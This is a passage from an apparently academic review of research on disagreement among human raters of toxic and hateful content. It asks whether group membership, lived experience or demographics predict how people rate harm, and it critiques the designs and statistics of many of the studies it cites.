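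The wording of the question may explain part of this, because raters judged whether a post would be toxic *to the group it was about*. A Jewish rater could judge a post about Jews by her own reaction, while a rater who wasn't Jewish had to guess how other people would react. Suvarna and colleagues suggest that heightened sensitivity toward certain groups in the United States leads outsiders to overestimate harm. An outsider who knows that jokes about women often cause offence may guess "toxic" to be safe, but may have heard much less about which remarks offend Asian Americans.

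Adding context reduced disagreement between targeted groups and outsiders on posts about Asian and Black people but increased it on posts about the other six groups, mostly because outsiders missed more harm. Raters judged some statements harmless on their own but toxic once they saw the surrounding conversation, particularly statements about Muslims, women and Black people.

Chance matters even more with these panels of three than with the panels of five. Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement beyond chance, ranged from 0.30 for posts about LGBTQ+ people to 0.47 for posts about women. If all the raters came from a single population that called 40% of posts toxic and had an alpha of 0.35, two panels of three would reach opposite majorities on roughly 20–25% of posts, under simple assumptions about how opinion varies between posts. Most of the 27.5% could therefore be ordinary disagreement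 between individuals. The imbalance between missed harm and amplified harm is better evidence of a group difference, because chance would produce both equally often.

### Whether insiders are simply more sensitive

It is natural to assume that people are quicker than outsiders to see harm in texts about their own group. The best support for this comes from a study of ableism (prejudice against disabled people). In *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending*, Phutane, Seelam and Vashistha (2024) recruited 130 disabled and 60 non-disabled raters, who each scored up to 10 comments from a set of 200 on ten-point scales.

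| Average score | Disabled raters | Non-disabled raters |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity of 175 ableist comments | 7.07 | 6.01 |
| Toxicity of 25 other comments | 2.55 | 2.44 |
| Ableism of 175 ableist comments | 7.15 | 6.19 |
| Ableism of 25 other comments | 2.23 | 2.25 |

Disabled raters were about a point harsher than everyone else on the ableist comments but almost the same on the rest, which is a rater-by-item interaction. About two thirds of the ableist comments were patronising or intrusive rather than openly hostile. One congratulated a blind person on their amazing fashion sense "even though you can't see", and disabled raters gave it an average toxicity score of 8.40. But they gave only 1.33 for ableism to a post that spelled out a slur against people with dwarfism to condemn it. Some were also forgiving about motives. When a commenter prayed for God to take away someone's wheelchair,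 one disabled participant suggested that people who say this may not realise that some people need a wheelchair permanently.

However, the way Phutane and colleagues found the comments made this result likely. They searched Twitter and Reddit for posts in which disabled people called something ableist or offensive, and added accounts that disabled people had given in earlier research. The ableist comments were therefore mostly ones that had already offended a disabled person. Such a set is good for revealing missed harm, but it has few comments that outsiders might consider ableist but disabled people would find acceptable. The ModelCitizens posts weren't selected this way, which may be why amplified harm showed up there.

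In *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations*, Giorgi, Cima and colleagues (2024) tested the assumption for 29 characteristics, such as being Mormon or being a woman, using a public collection of 135,556 hate speech labels from 8,472 raters. For each characteristic, they took the posts that attacked people who had it and compared the labels from raters who shared it with the labels from raters who didn't.

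The in-group and outsiders differed significantly for 16 of the 29 characteristics. The in-group was harsher in 10 cases and more lenient in 6. The differences were mild in most cases. Giorgi and colleagues took only the disagreements and subtracted the share in which the in-group was more lenient from the share in which it was harsher. The result was usually between −0.25 and 0.25. At 0.25, the in-group is harsher in 62.5% of disagreements and more lenient in 37.5%. The strong exceptions included transgender raters judging attacks on transgender people. Some of the other 13 characteristics may have had too few raters for a difference to reach significance.

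Even the ten cases of a harsher in-group may not all reflect special sensitivity. Older raters, for example, tended to be harsher than younger ones whichever group was targeted, so they would probably rate attacks on old people more harshly too. *Semantic Gradients Interactions in SSD* (2026) explains that the collection includes a score that corrects for each rater's leniency, but Giorgi and colleagues compared the raw labels. They also found that gay raters were generally harsher than other raters and lesbian raters generally more lenient. If that holds elsewhere, the labels from an "LGBTQ pool" could depend on its mix of gay and lesbian raters.

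Some outsiders may rate texts as more harmful than members of the targeted group do because they react to a word instead of the sentence around it. *Variationist* (2024) shows that, in the same collection, the word "gay" was more strongly associated with a hate speech label when the rater was straight than when the rater was gay or bisexual.

So insiders are not always more sensitive than outsiders. They were more sensitive to the ableist comments and the posts about Asian people, but not to the posts about women or Black people. A developer who recruited in-group raters to get stricter labels would sometimes get more lenient ones.

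### Disagreement within targeted groups

Comparing "the in-group" with "the out-group" makes it sound as if each group has one opinion. Reclaimed slurs, which members of the targeted group use among themselves with pride or affection, are a good test of whether it does. Outsiders are often unsure how to read these slurs, so it would help if insiders could settle how to read them.

In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (Chance, Pattichis and colleagues, 2026), 21 raters judged posts containing a slur that their own community had reclaimed. The three slurs target gay people (the f-word), women (the b-word) and Black people (the n-word). Each slur had a set of 100 posts, judged by six to nine raters. Raters said whether each post was derogatory and whether they would want a moderation system to report it as hate speech. They answered the second question twice, first supposing the author belonged to the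 group and then supposing the author didn't.

| Agreement (alpha) on | F-word | B-word | N-word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the post is derogatory | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Whether to report it if the author is in-group | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Whether to report it if the author is an outsider | 0.24 | 0.25 | −0.06 |

These raters barely agreed with one another, even though they were probably more alike in education and knowledge of content moderation than people in their wider communities. Chance and colleagues had recruited them through networks for Black, queer and women AI researchers. The study had too few raters for the exact figures to be reliable, and it included no outsiders, so it cannot show whether insiders agree with one another more or less than other people do.

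Some of the disagreement came from missing information. One rater took a tweet about wanting "a lemonade moment" as a reference to Beyoncé, while another thought it was nonsense. The raters also had no training, and some found the questions about types of reclamation hard to answer. Other disagreement seems to come from the raters' own backgrounds, and knowing more about a tweet's author wouldn't remove it. In interviews, seven of the raters described how their upbringing and personal history had shaped their attitudes to the words.

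However, raters were generally less inclined to report a post containing the f-word or the n-word when they supposed its author was in-group. A rater who sees only the text has to guess who wrote it, and two insiders with the same view of the slur may guess differently.

Insiders agreed much better on transphobia in *TIDEs* (Lameiro, Dunagan and colleagues, 2025). The lead researcher and one of four trans or nonbinary raters labelled each of 3,479 posts from YouTube, Reddit, Tumblr and Truth Social. They initially disagreed on 543 posts, or about 16%. Since 45% of the posts were finally labelled "transphobic", this corresponds to an alpha of roughly 0.7.

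Agreement was easier because the researchers had chosen raters who were familiar with online transphobia and had given them a shared list of examples, which the raters could add to. It also helped that many of the posts came from places where hostility to trans people is common and often blatant. The hard cases tended to involve language only indirectly about trans people, such as complaints about "males" that might be aimed at men in general or at trans women.

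The team settled all 543 disputes in meetings. In one disputed post, the writer couldn't understand why people called someone a girl when he looked like a guy. One rater thought the writer was misgendering a trans woman, and the other thought the writer was defending a trans man. Lameiro and colleagues say nobody could tell which reading was correct. The team labelled the post transphobic anyway, because the writer judged a person's gender by appearance. Like a majority vote, the final label hides the disagreement. TIDEs had no out-group raters either, so it can't show whether cisgender raters would have labelled the posts differently.

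Experts also disagree with one another. Kim, Tanase and Mallon (2026), in *DisaBench*, used four experts in accessibility and red teaming (deliberately trying to make AI systems misbehave), with lived experience of disability among them. The experts judged 525 replies from three language models to prompts about disability. Two experts labelled each reply harmful or safe, and they disagreed on 143 (27.2%). This rate isn't comparable with the 27.5% in ModelCitizens, which compares panels of three rather than individuals.

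The experts agreed least on replies to prompts designed to provoke pity or erasure (ignoring a disability where it matters). Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance much as alpha does, was 0.09 for pity and 0.18 for erasure. They agreed most about stereotypes and physical danger, such as telling a blind person to touch a hot pan to check whether an egg is done. Disabled people may all recognise that such advice is dangerous but disagree about whether a sympathetic remark is insulting.

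The four experts also rated the prompts themselves from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. Their median scores ranged from 2 to 4, so some rated much more harshly than others, but all four ranked the categories of harm in almost the same order (correlation 0.99). Kim and colleagues report that each expert gave the highest ratings to the categories closest to their own disability. It is hard to see how both findings can be largely true, because if people with different disabilities rank the categories almost identically, their top categories must be mostly the same.

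A fifth expert, who had no lived experience of disability, settled the 143 disputed replies, calling 57 harmful and 86 safe. Kim and colleagues see this as a sign that people without such experience overlook subtle harms. But the two original experts on each reply had split, so half of the original votes were for "safe", compared with 60% of the fifth expert's. Because only one person settled the disputes, the difference could easily be due to that person's general leniency.

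### Why membership is only a proxy for experience

Insiders may disagree partly because the group includes people with very different lives. Phutane and colleagues counted anyone with a disability as an insider. Among the disabled participants in the whole project, 58% reported a psychological disorder, 38% had a mobility impairment and 32% were blind or had low vision, and many reported more than one disability. The comments targeted nine kinds of disability, so a wheelchair user might have rated a comment about autism.

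Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed (2026), in *Activating the Annotator*, tried to recruit for lived experience more deliberately. They wrote 30 ambiguous posts about immigration, religion and gender that people with direct experience would plausibly read differently. They used a recruitment platform's filters to find 52 raters with relevant experience and 52 without it. The first group felt the posts were more relevant to their own lives (an average of 3.38 out of 5, against 2.97), but the two groups didn't differ significantly in how harmful they found the posts (p = 0.61).

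The filters were crude. For the posts about gender and sexuality, being a woman was enough to count as having lived experience. Seven of the 52 raters whom the filters classed as lacking experience said they had direct personal experience of the topic. Raters also explained their judgments by referring to parts of their lives that the filters didn't cover. For instance, some of the straight men recruited as outsiders for the posts about gender drew on their social class or the region where they grew up. With about 50 people on each side, spread over three topics, the study could also have missed a moderate difference. Munir and colleagues' result therefore suggests that a few recruitment filters are a poor way to identify lived experience, but it doesn't show that lived experience makes no difference.

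The other comparisons have the same weakness. The ModelCitizens researchers, for example, collected only demographic information about their raters. Comparing raters only by group membership can hide a large effect of experience. Suppose 30% of a group's members and 10% of outsiders have suffered the abuse a text describes (the outsiders perhaps because people mistook them for members), and having suffered it raises a person's score by one point. If nothing else differs, the average gap between the groups will be only 0.2 points. The same gap could also arise if experience had no effect.

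## Experiments on what lived experience adds to a judgment

When raters with relevant lived experience rate a text differently from other raters, the difference alone doesn't show who is right. Some researchers have tried to find out by comparing raters' judgments with those of someone who knows more about the text, such as its author. Others vary what raters are thinking about and see whether their ratings change.

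### Comparing raters with the author

Emotions suit the first approach because people can usually say what they felt when they wrote a post. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked 123 American social media users to upload posts they had written in the past year and mark the emotions in each, from a list of 27 plus "neutral". For each of the 729 posts, six other people then marked the emotions they thought the author had expressed. Three of the six shared the author's age group, gender and race, and the other three differed on at least two of these.

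On average, raters who shared the author's background found 39% of the emotions the author had marked, compared with 35% for raters who didn't (p = 0.011). Raters with a shared background were also correct at least as often in the emotions they chose (32% against 30%), so they didn't find more simply by ticking more boxes.

The gap looks much wider after a majority vote. The researchers scored each panel of three from 0 (no match with the author) to 1 (a perfect match). The median score was 0.29 for panels that shared the author's background and 0 for the others. With so many emotions to choose from, three raters often pick three different ones, and all three are discarded for lack of a majority. A small difference between individual raters can therefore determine whether a panel matches the author at all.

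Language models from 2024 did better than either group of people. They averaged 0.40 across the emotions, against 0.32 for raters who shared the author's background and 0.28 for the rest. Part of the models' lead may come from the voting, since their labels agreed with one another more than people's did. Still, it is evidently possible to read an author well without sharing the author's background.

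Shared background in this study meant only age, gender and race, so the four-point advantage is not direct evidence about lived experience. The answer key is also imperfect. Some authors marked "neutral" on posts full of emotional language, and Li and colleagues suspect that others answered carelessly.

Other studies confirm that outsiders are poor at this task. *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025) measured agreement between people in customer service conversations and outside raters of their emotions, and found an average alpha of only 0.21. Adding more outsiders may not help much. *Emotion Experience, Expression, and Perception* (2026) reports that a majority vote among readers was only slightly better than a single reader at judging how authors had felt about an event. Readers may all make the same wrong assumption. In an experiment described in *Where are We in Event-centric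 Emotion Analysis?* (2023), someone wrote about organizing an aunt's funeral service. Most readers thought the author was sad, but the author was proud.

Outsiders can also both understate and overstate what someone felt. In *CAREBench* (Sun, Gross and colleagues, 2026), five observers read each of 500 people's accounts of events in their own lives. The observers rated negative feelings as slightly weaker than the writers themselves did, but chose "panicked", "lonely" and "guilty" more often.

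Some evidence suggests that outsiders judge a speaker's feelings better when the subject matters personally to the speaker. In *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026) tested models trained on outsiders' labels against speakers' own reports of how positive or negative they felt. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the models scored about 0.3 overall but 0.6 to 0.8 on personally important subjects. Outsiders might likewise judge the feelings in a distressed account of abuse better than those in a cheerful post about a pet.

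These findings apply only partly to judgments of harm. A recipient's fear of a message is a fact about that person, like the author's pride in the funeral, and researchers can ask about it. Whether the message is bad enough to remove is a separate question, because fair criticism can hurt someone badly and a vicious threat may not upset its target. Li and colleagues treat toxicity as a task that benefits from a range of outside views.

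### Comparing raters with victims of bullying

*You Don't Know How I Feel* (Kim, Razi and colleagues, 2021) studied bullying, a subject closer to harm, using posts from TalkLife, a peer-support app whose users file each post under one of 33 topics. The researchers took 1,200 posts from the bullying topic and 800 from mental health, family, friends and relationships, leaving out any that contained "bully" or a variant of it. Five students sorted the same posts into the five topics. After meeting to discuss the disputed cases, they classed 535 posts as bullying, fewer than half as many as the users had.

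Kim and colleagues say the students had previously suffered bullying or come across accounts of it, so the result doesn't show that people without experience of bullying miss most of it. The posts' authors had the advantage because they knew what had happened to them. One post, written mostly in capitals, protests that wearing a short skirt is not an invitation to touch someone. Its author filed it under bullying, perhaps because of something that had happened to them, but the post doesn't mention any such event. Someone who had been bullied at another school by other people couldn't tell whether there was one. When developers recruit raters for lived experience, those raters are usually in the students' position, because they don't know what happened to the person who wrote the post.

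The rules also widened the gap, because the students agreed to label a post "not bullying" if they were unsure, while an author who wanted advice could file a post under bullying for any reason.

The researchers then trained text classifiers on each set of labels and tested them on new posts, treating the authors' topics as the correct answers. The table gives the results for logistic regression, a simple type of classifier, averaged over two versions of the training data.

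| Labels used in training | Flagged out of 100 posts filed under bullying | Flagged out of 100 posts filed elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Authors' | 72 | 49 |
| Students' | 29 | 9 |

The classifier trained on authors' labels caught far more of the bullying posts than the second classifier, but it also flagged nearly half of the other posts. A lower threshold alone could explain this. If the classifiers' scores follow bell curves of equal width, lowering the second classifier's threshold until it also flagged 49 of the other posts would let it catch about 78 of the bullying posts, slightly more than the first classifier caught. So the result doesn't show that victims' labels make a classifier any better at telling bullying from other posts.

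Kim and colleagues defend their answer key by arguing that an event is bullying if the victim experiences it as bullying, whatever the other person intended. On that definition, victims can't be wrong about their own cases, so an experiment can't test their accuracy. The definition suits some purposes better than others. A support service loses little by offering help to someone who doesn't need it, but a platform that bans people needs to know what those people did. Kim and colleagues similarly favour victims' labels for peer support and outsiders' labels for removing players from online games where vulgar language is normal.

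### Judging texts that have no answer key

For most texts raters see, nobody can ask the author or the target. An early alternative was to compare ordinary raters with people who knew the subject well. In *Are You a Racist or Am I Seeing Things?* (2016), Waseem compared the hate speech labels of feminist and anti-racist activists with those of untrained raters recruited online. The two groups disagreed systematically, as Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz note in *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (2021). This comparison can't show that the activists were right. Even if they were, the reason might be their reading, politics or discussions with other activists rather than lived experience, since people can campaign against racism without having been its target.

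A harm rating can combine several questions, and some of them have right answers, even though Prabhakaran and colleagues observe that there is often no single right answer about what is offensive. When a rater objects to a chatbot's nickname for a Roma family, researchers can check whether people use the word as a slur and ask a sample of Roma people whether it insults them. With much more effort, they could study whether jokes like this lead to worse treatment. If raters with lived experience predict the results better than other raters, they have knowledge that the others lack.

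No such check can settle whether a chatbot should ever make a joke that insults some people and amuses others, because that is a question of values.

### Changing what raters have in mind

Researchers can't give people a history of abuse for an experiment, but they can change what raters think about before judging a text. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019), Sap, Card and colleagues collected ratings of 1,351 tweets, some of them in African American English. One group of raters saw only the tweets, while another was told to consider the author's likely race, based on the dialect. For tweets in African American English, the first group judged that the tweet could offend someone in 42.5% of ratings, compared with 30.1% in the second group.

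A hint about the author therefore made ratings more lenient, even though the raters' own experience had not changed. The raters may have understood the tweets better, or they may have wanted to avoid looking prejudiced. Sap and colleagues acknowledge the second possibility, and about 75% of their raters were White.

Munir and colleagues tried to bring raters' own lives to mind instead. Their use of recruitment filters to find raters with and without relevant experience was only one half of a two-by-two design. In the other half, 60 of the 104 raters had a guided conversation about their lives before judging any posts, and 44 did not. The procedure, called AXLE, has four steps:

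1. The rater describes their connection to the topic (immigration, religion or gender) and reads a short scene about it, such as a heated town meeting over housing for migrants.
2. A chatbot asks about the rater's own life for up to five turns. If an answer is very short, it asks for a specific memory.
3. A language model turns the conversation into a first-person account of at least 120 words, which the rater reviews.
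4. The rater judges ten posts, with the account available on the screen. For each post, they give a harm score from 1 to 5, name the group it targets, explain their reading and say how relevant it felt to their identity or experience.

The control group went straight to the posts, and their introduction to the study didn't mention lived experience. The synthetic posts contained no slurs and could pass for ordinary opinions. One reads, "There's nothing wrong with wanting your hometown to stay recognizable."

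| Result | With conversation | Without conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Average harm score | 3.12 | 2.78 |
| Average among raters selected for relevant experience | 3.16 | 2.88 |
| Average among other raters | 3.08 | 2.68 |
| Labels of "clearly harmful" | 17.3% | 9.5% |
| Labels of "not harmful" | 17.3% | 23.2% |
| Average entropy of a post's labels | 2.05 bits | 1.88 bits |
| Agreement (alpha) | 0.066 | 0.111 |

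The difference in average harm scores was significant when the researchers treated each rater as one observation (p = 0.029). In a random pair with one rater from each group, the rater who had had the conversation would have the higher average harm score about 62% of the time.

Entropy measures how evenly labels are spread over the five options. It equals −Σ p log₂ p, where p is each option's share of the labels. It is 0 if everyone chooses the same option and 2.32 bits if all five are equally popular. Raters who had the conversation were harsher on average but also more divided.

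### Whether AXLE activated lived experience

Munir and colleagues conclude that a rater's experience works less like a fixed attribute than a state that a task can activate. The recruitment filters made no significant difference to harm scores, but the conversation did, even among raters the filters classed as lacking relevant experience. Raters' explanations also changed. In a sample of 24 raters, the share of explanations drawing on the rater's own position or knowledge rose from 21% to 51%, while the share relying only on the literal wording fell from 41% to 13%.

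An alternative explanation is a demand effect, in which raters guess what the researchers want and provide it. A rater who has just told a chatbot about painful memories may assume that the posts are supposed to be harmful. Munir and colleagues recognise this risk but argue that the increase in entropy counts against it, because raters should have agreed more if the conversation had pushed them all toward one reading.

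A push in one direction can also increase entropy, which weakens this argument. Suppose that 30%, 30%, 20%, 15% and 5% of raters give a post scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, respectively. The entropy is 2.13 bits. If a third of the raters at each score below 5 then go up by one point to please the researchers, the average rises by 0.32 points, close to the 0.34 in the experiment. The entropy rises to 2.24 bits, even though every change was upward, because more raters now use the top of the scale.

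The posts about gender are better evidence for the researchers' view. Their average harm score hardly moved (2.94 without the conversation and 2.88 with it), but the entropy of the scores rose from 1.74 to 2.11 bits, which suggests that raters moved in opposite directions. However, there were only six of these posts, each with 12 raters per group. On the immigration posts, which had more than half of all the raters, agreement rose slightly with the conversation, from 0.082 to 0.096.

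The opening scene may also have affected the ratings. The control group didn't read one, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the scene from that of the conversation. In the scene about religion, a bakery celebrates a minority's religious holiday and then faces hostile reviews and calls for a boycott. Harm scores rose most for posts about religion, from 2.53 to 3.33. Raters who had just read that scene might judge these posts more harshly without recalling anything from their own lives.

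It is also unclear whose experience the written accounts conveyed. The researchers compared 12 accounts with the original conversations, and five contained something the rater's words didn't support. Of the explanations they examined, 44% had no detectable connection to the rater's account, and two raters ended all ten of their explanations with the same sentence.

Even if the researchers are right about activation, they activated more than lived experience of the harm. Many raters without relevant experience drew on where they had grown up or the culture around them. Those memories may well affect how someone reads a post about immigration, but they are not memories of being attacked as an immigrant. Harm scores rose more among raters without relevant experience (by 0.40 points) than among those selected for it (by 0.28), but with 22 to 30 raters in each of the four groups, the difference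 could easily be due to chance.

The experiment also didn't test whether the conversation made anyone's judgments better. The researchers designed every post to echo the language of people who want to exclude a group, and they included no innocent posts that looked similar. A rater who became more suspicious of everything would therefore have produced the same increase as one who learned to spot coded hostility.

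### Asking raters to reflect as they judge

In *Label from Somewhere*, Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026) asked raters to examine their own background in the middle of the task, a method they call reflexive annotating. Thirty raters scored the fairness of a job advert and a beauty advert. They then highlighted passages that seemed fair or unfair, tagged each with the parts of their identity that had shaped their reaction, and explained why. The researchers interviewed five of the raters afterwards.

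Reflection led some raters to notice things they had missed. One woman first called the job advert "very fair", then realised that its demand for native English speakers could exclude bilingual people who speak perfect English. This is a modest example of a better-informed judgment, since anyone can check what the advert says and whom it would exclude. But she didn't need to have been excluded that way herself to notice the problem.

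Personal feelings could also lead raters to react in opposite ways. The beauty advert promised "the flawless fairness you truly deserve". A Black woman who was unhappy with her skin said this made her feel good, while a White woman took it as an insult to her looks. Both reactions came from how the women felt about their own appearance, and neither settles whether the advert is fair.

The study had no comparison group, so it can't show how often reflection changed people's scores or whether a second reading alone would have changed them too. It does show some drawbacks. One man found it emotional to return to childhood memories, and a White woman felt guilty about her advantages. Some raters wrote only a word or two, and Arzberger and colleagues also report that some engagement was performative. The task took 32 minutes on average for two short texts.

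### What a decisive test would need

A better experiment would use texts with known effects. For instance, researchers could collect messages from people who had recorded at the time whether each message frightened them and what the sender did next. Half might be real attacks and half innocent messages that look similar, such as rough jokes between friends. Raters who called everything harmful would do no better than chance, and researchers could measure how well a rater tells the two kinds apart separately from how readily that rater calls a message harmful.

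The raters should include both members of the targeted group and outsiders, with some in each group who have suffered this kind of abuse and some who haven't. Researchers should ask about abuse well before the rating task, and also record raters' attitudes and any abuse they have witnessed. Comparing members of the same group would then help separate the effect of experience from that of identity. People who have suffered abuse could still differ in other ways from those who haven't, because researchers can't assign that experience at random.

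Researchers can, however, randomly assign what raters do before the rating task. Some raters could talk about relevant experiences, while others talk for the same amount of time about something equally personal but unrelated, such as a bereavement. If only the first conversation made experienced raters more accurate, that would support the idea that a task can activate useful knowledge. This experiment would need far more people than AXLE had. Detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations between two groups' averages with 80% power takes about 175 raters per group. Showing that the conversation helps experienced raters more than other raters by the same margin takes about 350 in each of four groups.

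A third set of raters could read a short guide to the relevant slurs and tactics instead of having a conversation. If the guide made outsiders as accurate as people who had suffered the abuse, the advantage of lived experience would be knowledge that developers could teach other raters. If the people who had suffered the abuse still read the messages more accurately, developers would have a reason to consult them that doesn't depend on whose values should prevail.

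## How well background predicts an individual's ratings

Even when groups differ in their average ratings, a rater's age, race or history of abuse may not accurately predict how that rater would judge the next text, because people within each group also disagree with one another. If such predictions were accurate, a developer could use them to estimate the views of people who never took part.

### Group averages and individual raters

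The ecological fallacy is the mistake of assuming that individuals resemble the average of their group. In the earlier example, past targets of abuse score a comment more harshly than other raters, averaging 3.5 compared with 3.0, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. If the scores in each group follow a bell curve, the curves overlap by about 80%. When one rater is picked at random from each group, the past target gives the higher score only 64% of the time.

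A rater's own past scores can be much more informative than their background. Suppose a quarter of the variance within each group comes from lasting differences in how severely raters score, and the rest from reactions to particular texts. The table shows the typical error (the square root of the average squared error) of the best guess at a rater's next score, assuming we know the average score for each text.

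| What is known about the rater | Typical error |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.031 |
| Group | 1.000 |
| One past score | 0.985 |
| Twenty past scores | 0.885 |
| Group and twenty past scores | 0.885 |

In this example, a single past score is slightly more useful than the rater's group. After twenty scores, the group adds almost nothing, because the scores already reflect any effect the group had on the rater's severity. Group membership could still help if the groups differed mainly on particular texts, such as attacks on one of the groups, since a rater's general severity wouldn't reflect those differences.

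### Past labels against demographics

Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, tested whether demographics help a model that already learns from each rater's labels. They used 111,780 toxicity labels from 5,002 raters in the survey by Kumar and colleagues. Their starting model had a shared component that processed the comment and a separate output layer for each rater. They then tested gender, age, education and sexual orientation one at a time, adding a layer for each group. As a control, they shuffled raters between the groups.

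They measured accuracy with an F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, and averaged it over toxic and non-toxic labels. For women's labels, the score was 62.23 out of 100 without the group layers, 62.25 with them and 62.41 with shuffled groups. None of the differences was significant, for women or any other group. This means that gender adds little once a model has learned from about 17 of a rater's own labels, as in the last row of the table above, not that the groups rate alike.

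In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) compared demographics and past labels directly. They trained the open model Llama 3 to predict individual ratings in five datasets, covering intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, sentiment and the safety of chatbot conversations. The model received the text alone, the text with the rater's age, gender, race and education, or the text with an ID number for the rater. The ID number doesn't describe the rater, but it lets the model connect a new case with the same rater's labels in the training data.

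When the texts were new but the raters were familiar, demographics improved the predictions slightly and ID numbers improved them much more. Adding demographics to ID numbers made no substantial difference. When the raters were new too, neither demographics nor ID numbers noticeably improved on predictions from the text alone.

The model was evidently using unusual combinations of age, gender, race and education to identify individual raters. Its predictions improved mainly for raters whose combination was unique, and little for those with common combinations. If it had learned how older women tend to rate, its predictions should also have improved for older women it hadn't encountered.

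That is easy to do in a small dataset. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (Xu, Derricks and colleagues, 2025) reports that the offensiveness data had 262 raters with 177 different combinations of five attributes. At least 92 of those raters therefore had a combination that nobody else shared.

### What survey answers add

Developers can also ask raters about their habits and opinions. Jaggi, Murali and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Accurate and Data-Efficient Toxicity Prediction when Annotators Disagree*, using the toxicity data from Kumar and colleagues. The survey answers included which forums raters used, whether they had seen toxic comments and whether they considered such comments a problem. The table gives the average error, on a scale from 0 to 4, for two of the four models tested, one built on a small text-processing model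 from OpenAI and the other on a large one.

| Information given to the model | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| Text and demographics | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Text and past ratings | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Text, past ratings and survey answers | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| The same, plus guessed demographics | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| The same, plus true demographics instead | 0.66 | 0.61 |

Once the small model had past ratings and survey answers, adding true demographics reduced its error by only 0.01. The two models not in the table improved by the same amount. The large model improved by 0.08, which looks like a serious exception.

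However, the large model had done worse with past ratings and survey answers than with past ratings alone. It also improved by 0.03 when the researchers added demographics that another model had guessed from the ratings and survey answers, even though those guesses contained no new information about the rater. Some of the 0.08 improvement therefore probably came from the model using its inputs better, rather than from new information in the demographics. Compared with past ratings alone, the full set of information reduced the error by 0.05.

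Even very simple personalisation can work better than demographics. Kumar and colleagues adjusted the score at which the Perspective filter counted a comment as toxic. Choosing this threshold for each individual improved accuracy by 86%, compared with 22% when it was chosen for each demographic group. These gains are relative, and an 86% gain is possible only if accuracy started below 54%. Such a low starting point isn't surprising, because most of the comments were borderline and no single threshold could suit raters who disagreed about them.

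The PluriHarms survey found a similar pattern for requests to AI assistants. Rater traits explained little of the variance in harm scores. Adapting safety models to individual raters significantly improved predictions of their scores, but considerable error remained.

### Studies that find more signal

Some researchers blame the disappointing results on crude models of demographics. Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations*, argue that a single attribute can't capture someone's social position, and that a separate output layer for each rater needs more than about twenty labels to learn from. They combined up to eight attributes, including political ideology. They also trained the model to represent raters similarly if they gave a text the same label and differently if they didn't.

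On a public hate speech collection, their model had an F1 score of 0.725 for the hateful label, compared with 0.415 for a model that used only the text. On the toxicity data from Kumar and colleagues, the scores were 0.645 and 0.486. Both gains are much larger than those found in either study by Orlikowski and colleagues.

Most of the hate speech gain disappears with a better text-only model. When Zhang and Çöltekin replaced the component that converts text into numbers with either of two alternatives, the text-only model's score rose to about 0.70, and the demographic model scored about 0.71. A gap of 0.03 to 0.04 remained on the toxicity data. The comparison also favours the demographic model because it learned from individual labels, while the text-only model learned from majority votes.

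The numbers of raters imply that nearly everyone who rated the hate speech test set, and at least two thirds of those who rated the toxicity test set, also supplied training labels. The eight background attributes may have been enough to identify many of them.

Xu and colleagues tried a different design, a mixture of experts, which contains several small networks. For each prediction, a gate selects two or three of them based on the text, the rater and the rater's demographics, so different networks can specialise in the rating habits of different groups. For every demographic group in the toxicity data, this model had lower error than the other models it was compared with. It did worse than some of them on the DICES chatbot conversations, where background predicted little.

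The main comparison was between models with different designs, so it can't show how much demographics contributed. The model also learned a representation of each rater, and in four of the five datasets, 85% to 92% of the raters appeared in both the training and test data. The toxicity result is the most persuasive because only 40% of its raters appeared in both, so the model couldn't rely as heavily on individual raters' habits.

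Cai and Zafarani (2026), in *When Does Demographic Information Help?*, investigated the conflict. They randomly split the hate speech collection into training and test sets 1,400 times, with no comment or rater appearing in both sets. For each split, they measured how much demographics improved the AUC, the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen hateful case above a randomly chosen harmless one.

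Demographics improved predictions more when raters in the training set mostly agreed and raters in the test set often disagreed. Clear training labels make it easier to learn how background matters, but when everyone labels a test comment alike, there are no differences for background to explain. Demographics also helped more when there was more training data and when the same combinations of attributes appeared in both sets. Adding demographics raised the AUC from 64.7% to 66.0% in one favourable case and left it at 90.4% in an unfavourable one.

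Cai and Zafarani then built a model that starts with a prediction from the text and uses demographics to adjust it, mainly when that prediction is uncertain. The adjustment helped most on disputed comments and sometimes hurt on comments that everyone labelled the same way. The table lists the model's gains alongside the other results.

| Study | Data | Attributes | Test raters also in training | Comparison model | Gain from background |
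|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orlikowski and colleagues, 2023 | Toxicity | One at a time | All | Learns each rater's past labels | None significant |
| Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025 | Five tasks | Four | All | Text only | Small, mainly for unique combinations |
| Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025 | Five tasks | Four | None | Text only | Negligible |
| Zhang and Çöltekin | Hate speech, toxicity | Up to eight | Most | Text only, trained on majority votes | Large with one text component, small with two others |
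| Xu and colleagues | Five tasks | Four to eight | 40–92% | Other designs | Lower error on some datasets, not due to background alone |
| Cai and Zafarani | Hate speech | Several | None | Text only | 0.2–0.3 points of AUC |
| Cai and Zafarani | Offensiveness | Several | Nearly all | Text only | 2.3–4.2 points of AUC |

Large gains appear only where most test raters are familiar and the comparison model hasn't learned their habits. Cai and Zafarani instead attribute their larger gain to the offensiveness data having few comments, many of them disputed, which gave a text-only model more to get wrong. That may be right, but this was also the dataset in which many raters had a unique background, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

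Knowing an unfamiliar rater's background makes predictions of their ratings only a tiny bit better, though the gain is probably not zero. A developer who wants to know what a particular person thinks will usually learn more by asking them for a few labels than by collecting a long list of attributes.

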